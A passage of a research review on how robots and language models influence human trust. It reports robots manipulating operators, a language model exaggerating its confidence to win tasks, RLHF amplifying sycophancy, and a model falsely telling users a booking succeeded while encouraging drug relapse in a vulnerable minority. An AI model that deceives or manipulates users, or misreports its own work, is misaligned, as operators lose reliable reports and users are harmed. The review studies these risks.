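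Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology, but it describes a different behaviour. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, give the example of a teacher who uses reverse psychology by telling a bright pupil that he will always be in his sister's shadow, hoping that he will work harder to prove the teacher wrong. The pupil's reaction is called anticonformity, and Nail and colleagues explain it by motives such as resentment at a threat to one's freedom or dislike of the person speaking. A person can doubt a robot's sensors without either motive. Nail and colleagues also report that in Solomon Asch's experiments, where a group gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines, only one of the 984 responses that could have moved away from the group's answer did so. This is only indirect evidence that people seldom do the opposite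 of what an adviser recommends, because the group gave opinions rather than advice.

A better argument for the assumption is that, on a yes-or-no question, advice that is right 25% of the time becomes right 75% of the time if the operator reverses it. An operator who had noticed that the advice was usually wrong would be sensible to reverse it, and people in experiments have learned to correct for reversed confidence signals. This explains why someone might reverse advice after many failures, but not why they would do so at the first site.

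The operator also has to discover that the advice was wrong. Searching a building reveals whether it held a threat, but many tasks give no such feedback, and without it people were still persuaded 48% of the time by a consistently wrong AI assistant, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Bhat's research group first gave its 45 participants a robot that assumed reverse psychology and had a reward for gaining trust, but did not test whether distrustful people did the opposite. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), the group changed the assumption:

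chance of following the advice = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is trust and q is the chance that the person would have chosen that action anyway. This chance is higher for actions that better serve the person's own goals. Under this model, if the robot and the person have the same values, the robot no longer gains by giving bad advice and needs no extra reward for trust.

But people may weigh injury and delay differently than the robot does. The group tested robots that learned a person's priorities from their choices. Among 12 students, trust was highest in the robot that also adopted those priorities. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang, 2023) describes two further experiments with 54 people in total. Adopting each person's priorities raised trust when the robot began with no information about what people wanted, but brought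 no clear benefit when it began with a good estimate from earlier participants.

### A robot that brings one plate

A more realistic model of the operator does not remove the problem when the robot's goal is different. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, illustrate this with a robot and a person setting a table. There are two trips to the kitchen, and only one of them can go each time, carrying up to two plates. Each gets a point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it, but pays a cost for their own carrying:

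cost of a trip = θ × (number of plates)²

The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The robot has both values, but the person doesn't know the robot's. The robot loses 0.2 points for carrying one plate and 0.8 for carrying two. The second plate is worth carrying because it earns 1 point and loses only 0.6. If the robot brings two plates on both trips, it scores 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the person scores 4.

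The robot can do better by bringing one plate on the first trip. A second plate adds 3θ to the cost, so a robot that ignored its effect on the person would bring two plates if its θ was below 1/3, one if it was between 1/3 and 1, and none if it was higher. The person sees one plate and concludes that the robot's θ is between 1/3 and 1. If every value from 0 to 1.5 seemed equally likely beforehand, their average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. The person therefore makes the second trip and brings two plates. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. The person scores 3 − 1 = 2, half their previous score, and the table has one plate fewer.

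The person would also have scored 2 if the robot had made the second trip with one more plate, so the outcome depends on both of them expecting the person to go. Losey and Sadigh assume this coordination and acknowledge that it may not hold in general.

They call this person "trusting" in a narrower sense than usual. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as it would if the person already knew its objective, and therefore that its actions are not meant to influence them. The person's reasoning is otherwise sound, and the robot never makes a false statement. Lee and See make much the same assumption when they say that trust between people and machines lacks symmetry.

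### What a fully rational person would conclude

Losey and Sadigh compare the trusting person with a rational one, who knows that the robot may choose its actions to influence them. A rational person realises that robots with a θ as low as 1/7 would gain by bringing one plate, because 3 − θ is greater than 4 − 8θ whenever θ is above 1/7. The person therefore takes one plate to mean that θ is between 1/7 and 1. Whether this protects them depends on their prior belief, and the comparison uses two, one in which every θ from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely and one in which low values are much more likely than high ones.

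| Prior belief about θ | Person | Robot brings | Person brings | Person's estimate of θ | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2 |
| All values equally likely | Rational | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.57 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Low values likelier | Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Low values likelier | Rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |

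With the even prior, the rational person does no better than the trusting one. They know that some robots bring one plate only to shift work onto the person, but these make up only about 22% of the robots that would bring one, so it is reasonable to believe that this robot has difficulty bringing two. With the other prior, the share rises to about 85%. A single plate would no longer convince a rational person that the robot has difficulty with two, so the robot gains nothing by bringing one and brings two. Suspicion protects this person even if they never catch the robot misleading anyone, but only because they already had good information about what robots of this kind can do.

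### Pulling the table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, each trying to limit their own effort. The robot that planned for a trusting person began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person took this as a sign that the robot's objective gave heavy weight to saving effort, and did more of the pushing. Both did better by their own objectives than when the robot behaved as if the person already knew its objective.

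The robot was less deceptive than it looks. In the simulation, the person's first estimate of how heavily the robot weighed its effort was about 0.1, when the true figure averaged 5, so pulling the wrong way moved the estimate towards the truth, at least at first. The plan also relied on the person learning from the robot's actions. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who did not learn, the robot could do worse than simpler ones because it had spent effort on a signal that had no effect.

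Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum on a cart. Each did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that pushed the pendulum off balance at the start. The second robot followed a simple rule inspired by the model of a trusting person, rather than computing a plan during the trials. Its supposed objective was to keep the pendulum upright and get the person more involved.

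With the unbalancing robot, people were active for a larger share of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it. On a seven-point scale, they agreed less that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright (3.45, versus 5.60 for the helpful robot). They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, so some were confidently wrong about what the robot was trying to do. But the agreement score also covered whether the robot's objective differed from their own, and participants who suspected that it did were right.

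The experiment does not establish that these beliefs made people work harder, because a falling pendulum takes more effort to save whatever anyone thinks of the robot. A comparison with random disturbances of the same size would have helped separate the two explanations.

### When people get used to the robot

Real people may also stop responding as the robot's model predicts. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot as influencing a person when the robot changes its behaviour in a way that raises its own expected reward and the person behaves differently as a result. The search robot and the plate robot both meet this definition.

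Sagheb and colleagues tested a simulated autonomous car that was rewarded for slowing other drivers down. It planned each encounter separately, assuming that a driver always responds the same way. Forty-five people chose their moves online and ten drove with a steering wheel, each meeting the car 36 times. At first they tended to give way. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often, although their choices at roundabouts did not change significantly. Those using the steering wheel made more progress along the road.

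Robots can also plan for this adaptation. In another experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone. One version of the drone earned an extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its objective, so it switched between giving way early and late. This version spent less time backing away from people than a drone with a fixed rule. In a third experiment, 20 drivers met a car that modelled how they would change over time. The car continued to slow them through 30 encounters in each road setting, and the drivers found it harder to predict than the simpler cars. Adding random noise to a simpler car's movements did not have the same lasting effect.

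These experiments measured driving and walking, not trust, but they suggest that experience can protect people from a trick that stays the same and that a planner can respond by becoming harder to predict. An operator trying to calibrate trust instead needs a robot whose behaviour becomes easier to predict with use.

### Is this manipulation?

Guo and colleagues often put "manipulate" in quotation marks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers four tests for the word: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it does harm. Under the paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how the behaviour affects some objective, so a system can have intent without having a mind.

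The search robot and the plate robot pass the first two tests, since their plans work by changing what a person believes or does. The pendulum robot fails the test of intent because it followed a fixed rule, so any intent to influence participants came from the researchers. The influence is hidden in all three cases, at least in the sense that nobody tells the person why the robot acts as it does.

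The harm to the operator depends on whether the robot shares the operator's goal. With a reverse-psychology operator, the misleading robot earns the team −768 points, compared with −878 for a robot that gives honest advice. The operator benefits during the mission but leaves it with a poor opinion of a good robot, which Guo and colleagues warn could eventually lead people to stop using it. The plate robot, by contrast, only shifts work to the person, whose score falls from 4 to 2.

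Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Trickery fits both robots best, because neither puts pressure on anyone and the plate robot relies on the person reasoning about what they see. Like the teacher, the search robot recommends the opposite of what it plans for the operator to do. It is fair to call this manipulation even though the robot and the operator have the same goal.

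Losey and Sadigh see a use for such influence in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave a patient with too little to do. A patient could agree in advance to a robot that sometimes helps less than it can, which would make the influence less hidden. But that patient would no longer be trusting in Losey and Sadigh's sense, and might not take reduced help as a sign that the robot could do no more.

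## Confidence reports as a means of being relied on

Unlike the robot that brought one plate, which gained by leaving work to its partner, commercial systems more often gain by getting work, because their providers earn money when operators hand tasks over. If such a system also reports how likely it is to succeed, an exaggerated report can lead an operator to hand over a task they would otherwise have withheld.

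Economists have modelled conflicts like this since the 1980s. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender and a receiver who want different things, where the sender has information the receiver needs. In every equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

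Suppose a system's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The operator wants to give it a share of the work equal to that chance, while the system's provider always wants ten percentage points more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual share and the share it wants. If the operator believed exact figures, the provider would do best by having the system add ten points to each. The most the system can credibly reveal is whether its chance is above or below 30%, and the operator responds with 65% or 15% of the work. At a chance of exactly 30%, the provider wants a 40% share, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so both messages serve it equally well. If the provider wanted 25 points more, no message would carry any information.

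Repeated dealings give the sender a reason to be accurate, at least for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a party that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can build a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. For example, a system might gain 1 point by exaggerating on a small task today and 10 points by exaggerating on a large task next week. If an operator who catches it will never use it again, the system does best to report accurately today and exaggerate next week. Its good record on small tasks is then poor evidence that it will report accurately on the large one.

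Concern for reputation can distort honest advice too. In a draft of *Political Correctness*, Stephen Morris (1997) gave the example of an investment adviser who cares only about the client but may keep quiet about a profitable trade because brokers with stock to get rid of would also recommend it. In an experiment on joint investments, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, found that leaders gave up potentially profitable advice to protect their credibility. Reputation doesn't reliably make people honest either. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, asked people to report private information to someone who would judge how well informed they were. Misreporting was common even where honest reporting could have been an equilibrium.

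### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues apply these ideas to an AI system that reports its own confidence. An operator works with the system for two rounds, with a new task in each. Each task is either easy or hard for the system, which has an accurate estimate of its chance of success in both cases. In the experiments, this chance was 85% for easy tasks and 15% for hard ones. The system reports one of the two figures, called "high" and "low" here, and the operator then either gives it the task or does the task manually.

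| What happens | Operator's payoff | System's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does the task by hand | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| System does the task and succeeds | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| System does the task and fails | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A finished task is worth 1 to the operator, manual work costs 0.5, and the system's fee is 0.1. Handing over a task with chance of success p therefore earns the operator p − 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0.5 earned by manual work when p is above 60%. The operator wants to hand over only the easy tasks, but the system earns its fee on every task it gets, even those it fails.

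The operator is unsure of both the system's honesty and its ability. An honest system always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one sends whichever report brings in more fees over the two rounds. 80% of tasks are easy for an able system and 20% for a less able one. The operator starts with a probability for each trait and uses Bayes' rule to update both on new evidence.

As with the automatic pump in the pasteurisation plant, the operator sees how the system performs only after handing over the task.

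The system weights the first fee by δ, a number between 0 and 1, and the second by 1 − δ. At δ = 0.25, the second fee counts three times as much as the first, so the system has good reason to protect its reputation.

### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is honest and a 50% chance that it is able, and expects even strategic systems to report accurately. The operator then relies on the system whenever it reports "high" confidence and does the task by hand whenever it reports "low". Now suppose a strategic system gets a hard task.

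If the system reports "low", it earns nothing. The operator also learns that the task was hard. Because less able systems face hard tasks more often, the operator lowers the probability that this system is able from 50% to 20%.

If the system reports "high", it earns 0.1. It will probably fail, but systems fail 15% of the time even when a "high" report is accurate, so an operator who expects accurate reports will attribute the failure to bad luck. The operator will also infer that the task was easy, which raises to 80% the probability they assign to the system being able.

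Exaggerating earns the system a fee and improves its reputation, so a strategic system would exaggerate and the operator's expectation would be wrong. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. Their proof excludes cases in which the two sides settle on a final round that is worse for both. The last round is the simplest case, because the system has no later fee to lose.

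The proof would still hold if the operator saw the outcome of every task, including rejected ones. A failure is evidence of exaggeration only to an operator who already suspects some, so an operator who expects all reports to be accurate would learn nothing about honesty from it.

### When reputation restrains exaggeration

Consider a more suspicious operator, who will rely on the system in the second round after a success or an admission that a task is hard, but not after a failure. Exaggerating on a hard task earns 0.1 × δ now, with an 85% chance of losing 0.1 × (1 − δ) later. It pays if

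δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means that δ is above about 0.46. A system that cares mostly about the first fee will therefore exaggerate on every hard task.

A more patient system can't do that, because the likely loss is too large. It can't stop exaggerating either, since the operator would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. In equilibrium, it exaggerates on a fraction of its hard tasks. In the simplest case, this fraction leaves the operator undecided about whether to give the system a second chance after one failure. The operator does so just often enough to make the two reports equally good for the system, which is about 61% of the time at δ = 0.25. Making the system more patient changes how often the operator gives it a second chance, but not how often it exaggerates.

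The fraction depends on what the operator believes. The figures below come from Arghal and colleagues' formulas, for an operator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is able. The middle columns assume that strategic systems always report "high".

| Probability that the system is honest | Success rate of "high" tasks | The same rate after one failure | Hard tasks a patient strategic system reports as "high" |
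|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 45% | 65% |
| 70% | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| 90% | 79% | 62% | 100% |

If the system has a 90% reputation for honesty, a report of "high" is still worth relying on after one failure, because 62% is above the 60% that the operator needs. The system therefore loses nothing by exaggerating, however patient it is, whereas a weaker reputation would give it a reason not to.

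The rate also rises at the other end of the table, for a different reason. If a system with a 50% reputation seldom exaggerated, a "low" report would mainly show that the task was hard, which lowers the operator's opinion of the system's ability. The operator would not rely on it in the next round, so the system would gain nothing from the admission in either round. A "low" report is better evidence of honesty when strategic systems exaggerate more often. If they exaggerate on 65% of hard tasks, the report raises the probability that the system is honest from 50% to 74%, which is just enough to keep the operator's trust.

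### When under-reporting can pay

A system that expects to fail can protect its reputation by getting the operator to reject it, because the operator then never sees the failure. An accurate report of low confidence has this effect on an ordinary operator. But Arghal and colleagues also found equilibria in which a strategic system reports low confidence on easy tasks.

Suppose only 30% of systems are honest and the strategic ones reverse every report. Systems then report "high" confidence on 30% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, so "low" is the better sign that a task is easy, and a well-informed operator relies on systems that report it. A strategic system reports "low" on an easy task to get the work. On a hard task it can report "high", and because the operator then doesn't rely on it, no failure appears on its record.

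This can't happen if most systems are honest. If 60% of systems are honest and the rest always reverse their reports, "high" still appears on 60% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. By the theorem, a system under-reports only if the operator thinks there is less than a 50% chance that it is honest, whatever the fee or the cost of manual work.

The reversal in these equilibria is partial. If strategic systems reported every hard task as "high", only honest systems would report hard tasks as "low". A failure after "low" would then be a sign of honesty, so strategic systems would no longer have a reason to avoid one.

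Such an equilibrium requires the operator to understand that reports mean the opposite of what they seem to mean, so it is a less likely problem in practice than exaggeration. However, participants in the earlier experiments did learn to correct for reversed confidence signals.

### A language model in the system's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, play the system. They explained the game and told the model that it was a strategic, high-ability system. They also gave it the operator's current beliefs and its true chance of success, so an exaggerated report couldn't result from misjudging its ability. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the payoff it expected in each round from reporting "high" and from reporting "low".

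The experiment crossed 25 combinations of the operator's beliefs with four values of δ, giving 100 states. In each state, the model received an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. It reported "high" on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. The rate for hard tasks was at least 50% in 75 of the states, and the highest rate in any state was 90%.

The model also exaggerated more to operators who trusted it more, reporting "High" on more hard tasks. Its rate of exaggeration rose by 15 percentage points as the operator's probability that it was honest went from 10% to 90%, and by about the same amount over the same range for ability. This makes its reports a case of responsive presentation.

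The theory's predictions for hard tasks depend on whether the operator's trust would survive a failure:

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust ends after a failure: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Trust ends after a failure: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

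The close match in the last two rows at low values of δ is partly a coincidence of averaging. For individual combinations of beliefs, the theory predicts rates from 14% to 93%, while the model's averages stayed between 52% and 62%. The model exaggerated more once δ passed the threshold of 0.46, as the theory predicts for a system with a fragile reputation. But it showed the same increase where a failure could not have made it lose the operator's trust.

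The model's written predictions help explain this. In states where the operator was certain to accept a "high" report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. Where the second fee was also certain, it expected to receive only 44% of that fee. Its choices were consistent with these predictions. Excluding the nearly one-third of answers in which the two reports had equal stated payoffs, it picked the report with the higher one 95% of the time. The model therefore exaggerated less than was profitable because it underestimated how willing the operator was to rely on it. A model that predicted operators more accurately might exaggerate more.

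The figure of 56% also depends on the prompt. Four other versions, tested in the same 100 states, gave rates between 62% and 86%. When the researchers asked only for a report, the model responded to δ but hardly at all to the operator's belief in its honesty. When they also asked it to predict the operator's decision, it responded to that belief but hardly at all to δ. They discarded results from a prompt that omitted the operator's aims, because the model often assumed that a dishonest system reports the opposite of the truth. The general finding is more robust than the exact rate, since the model exaggerated on more than half of hard tasks under each of the five prompts.

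### Real mathematics questions

A deployed system has to estimate its own chance of success. To include this step in their experiment, Arghal and colleagues used multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a public benchmark. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions. In each pair, the model answered the same question once in the ordinary way and once as the first round of the game, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 each time.

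| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or higher | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers and the rest from higher confidence. It is unclear why accuracy fell. The researchers shortened the prompt, removed a limit on answer length and dropped an instruction to reason about the operator, but none of these changes eliminated the difference. Part of the larger gap may therefore be unrelated to winning tasks.

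The smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of a loss to the operator than the average overconfidence is. An operator who knew that confidence was 19 points too high on average could subtract 19 points, but this would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the game, 56% of the model's reports were exactly 1.0. Among reports of 0.9 or higher, average confidence was 0.98 in both conditions, but accuracy was 74% in the game and 87% in the other condition. An operator who had learned how accurate such reports were in ordinary use would overtrust them in the game.

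### What exaggeration costs the operator

Arghal and colleagues measured harm as a share of the gains from delegation, the extra payoff an operator would get from an honest system over doing everything by hand. Suppose that in a single round, half of all systems are honest, half are able, and the operator knows this. On average, half of the tasks are easy. An operator with honest reports hands over the easy tasks, does the rest by hand, and earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 per task, a gain of 0.125 over manual work.

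If strategic systems report "high" confidence on 56% of hard tasks, the operator wrongly hands over 14% of all tasks. Each mistake loses 0.45, because a hard task yields 0.05 on average when the system does it and 0.5 when the operator does it by hand. The average loss across all tasks is 0.063, about half of the gain.

Knowing about the exaggeration doesn't help this operator. "High" tasks now succeed about 70% of the time, which is still above 60%, so it is still best to rely on all of them. The operator may know that more than one in five "high" reports is exaggerated but, as in the "sure" example, can no longer tell which from the reports.

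Across the 100 states and both rounds, an operator who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains from delegation. An operator who knew the reporting rule and made the best possible use of it would still lose about 48% of the gains to exaggeration, which is 71% of the first operator's loss, but would recover the other 20%.

The unrecoverable part of the loss ranges from 59%, when the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is honest, to 95%, when the operator thinks the chance is 90%. An operator who knows that most systems are strategic can avoid losses by working by hand, while one who knows that most are honest should usually keep relying on reports of "high" confidence and accept an occasional false one.

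Much of the 68% loss depends on an assumption about the second and last round. The model made reports only for the first round, and the researchers assumed that strategic systems would exaggerate on every hard task in the last, as the theory predicts. Two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where it is about 90% of the available gain, compared with about 46% in the first. If the model had continued to exaggerate at its first-round rates, the total loss for an operator who takes reports at face value would be nearer 46%.

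The calculation also applied an able system's reporting rule to less able systems. In 20 of the states, the researchers told the model that it had low ability, and it exaggerated about 11 percentage points less often. This is another reason the loss is somewhat overstated.

The harm is smaller when more of the systems are able. If all systems are strategic and none is able, an operator who relies on every "high" report loses 562% of the gains that honest reports would have brought, and would be far better off without the system. If all are able, the loss is 36%. The operator breaks even when about 64% of the systems are able.

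Suspicion can also lead to worse decisions. When more than about 73% of these strategic systems are able, an operator who takes reports at face value does better than one who understands the reporting rule but underestimates how many systems are able. The second operator correctly expects exaggeration but turns down too much good work.

### Two rounds and a simulated operator

Two rounds give the operator almost no record to learn from, since one failure is weak evidence. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent the rest of a longer relationship. This works if the operator decides based only on current beliefs and the current task's payoff, which rules out a policy of checking the system's record at intervals.

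With more tasks, such a policy could catch much of the exaggeration. An honest system fails on 15% of the tasks it reports as "high", while an able strategic system that always reports "high" fails on 29%. If an operator dropped any system that failed on 13 or more of its first 50 "high" tasks, it would remove an honest system about 3% of the time and the system that always reports "high" about 73% of the time. An able system that exaggerated on only a quarter of its hard tasks would still escape removal about 85% of the time. Such checks can limit exaggeration without eliminating it, and they would do little to deter a system near the end of its use.

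The experiments modeled the operator as a formula that used the exact success rates for easy and hard tasks and applied Bayes' rule without error. This simulated operator never handed over a task just to see what would happen. An operator who did would learn more about the system, but some of those tasks would fail.

Real people could make exaggeration either more or less beneficial to a system. An operator whose trust falls as slowly as it did in the pasteurisation experiments would let a system exaggerate several times before losing confidence in it, while one who reacts strongly to failures might stop relying on it after the first one.

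The incentives were also artificial. The researchers instructed the model to maximise a payoff that depended only on being used, and told it that a strategic system's report need not match its true chance of success. They did not tell it to exaggerate, and it gave accurate reports on 44% of hard tasks. Even so, the experiment shows only what this model does when given such an aim, so it doesn't show that the model has this aim in ordinary use. A further test could offer the same payoff without assigning the strategic role, which would help separate the effect of the payoff from that of the instruction.

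### What would make honest reports pay

The result depends most on the assumption that the system earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. This gives the system an incentive to take on hard tasks that the operator would rather do by hand.

Refunding the fee after a failure would not stop a system from exaggerating in the last round. Exaggerating on a hard task would still earn it 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 on average, while an accurate "low" would earn it nothing.

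Suppose the system's provider also had to pay the operator 0.1 after each failure. A hard task would then earn the system an average of 0.15 × 0.1 − 0.85 × 0.1 = −0.07, and an easy one 0.07. The system would gain only from tasks with a chance of success above 50%. The operator would get 0.9 from a success and 0.1 from a failure, compared with 0.5 from manual work, and so would want to hand over the same tasks. Accurate reports would then be an equilibrium in both rounds. The operator could rely on every "high" report without judging the system's character, and the system would have no reputation to protect by exaggerating.

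This solution requires someone to establish whether the system failed and to make the provider pay. The payment must also affect how the system reports its confidence, which is not guaranteed when one company bills the operator and another trains the model.

Rewarding a system directly for accurate confidence may still leave some exaggeration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that this happens when the same report also decides whether the system gets the task. The operator can compensate by requiring a higher reported confidence than the chance of success they need, provided that getting the task isn't worth too much to the system.

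## How training on user approval can shape what a model reports

In the Confidence Game, the model's prompt specified what it would earn by being used. Models can also exaggerate when no payoff is mentioned, because companies train them partly on people's approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly scored answers more likely. If people overrate confident or agreeable answers, the next version of the model produces more of them, even without a plan to influence anybody.

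### From raters' preferences to a model's habits

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In a common type of reward model, the difference between two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, gives the chance that a rater prefers the first:

chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

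Ideally, training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 points higher, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The table shows the effect on two models, assuming all agreeing answers have the same score and all corrections have the same lower score.

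| Strength of training (β) | Model that agreed 30% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 59% | 3% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees most of the time, unless the original model hardly ever agreed. Real scores vary more than this. Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers score extremely high. In their computational experiments, such differences in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

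The derivation also applies to confident wording, because it covers any measurable feature of an answer. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. It words its answers confidently on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, so its confident answers are right 85% of the time. If raters prefer confident wording 60% of the time regardless of correctness, training with β = 5 makes the model answer confidently on 99% of easy questions and 66% of hard ones. Its confident answers are now right only 78% of the time, although it still gets 75% of all questions right. An operator who succeeds 80% of the time by hand should have relied on the model's confident answers before this training, but not after it.

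### Between versions and within a conversation

In that example, the new version treats all users alike. Its reporting rule depends on the reactions of thousands of earlier raters, just as the car maker updates its software because too many drivers switch lane-keeping off. This breaks calibration's premise that the reporting rule stays steady. Operators can learn the new rule, but some of the information in the old version's wording may be permanently lost.

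A model that adjusts its answers to the user within a conversation violates a different premise, that the rule determining what a system reports does not depend on the operator's trust or reactions. The model's parameters usually stay the same during a conversation, but its answers depend on the messages so far. A model that has learned to agree with whatever belief a user expresses will therefore answer a doubtful user and a confident one differently, even if both use the same version.

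Training on average ratings can thus teach a model to tailor its answers to individuals. How closely it can do this depends on what information it has about the person giving the rating. A paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, so the model has no information about that rater and can learn only what pleases raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, their messages may reveal what each user would approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give this as a reason to expect more targeted behaviour from training on user feedback.

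### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with paid evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

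The researchers then sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
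|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns compare the versions only on questions that both got wrong, so the later version's errors were harder to spot. It invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier version's, so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

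A later check of the code has weakened this evidence. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passages. Training therefore had little means of rewarding correct arguments over merely plausible ones.

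Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or recruit evaluators. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

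The evaluators in the original experiment approved more wrong answers even though they had the passages. But the experiment is best read as evidence of what approval-based training can do when the reward cannot depend on the truth. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often get approval by being right.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of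 the trip.

This false report about the system's own performance arose because users rated what the model told them without knowing the true outcome. None of them could see what the tool had done, so the behaviour did not depend on singling out gullible users. A traveller would discover the error at the airport, long after giving the rating.

In another task, users did differ in what they approved of. They told a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings to encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to advise the others appropriately. It used cues in how users described themselves, and the effect persisted when those descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

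Average results can hide this targeting. If a model gave harmful advice to every user in the 2% and to nobody else, a test on a representative sample would record harmful advice in only 2% of conversations. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the targeting model and the original.

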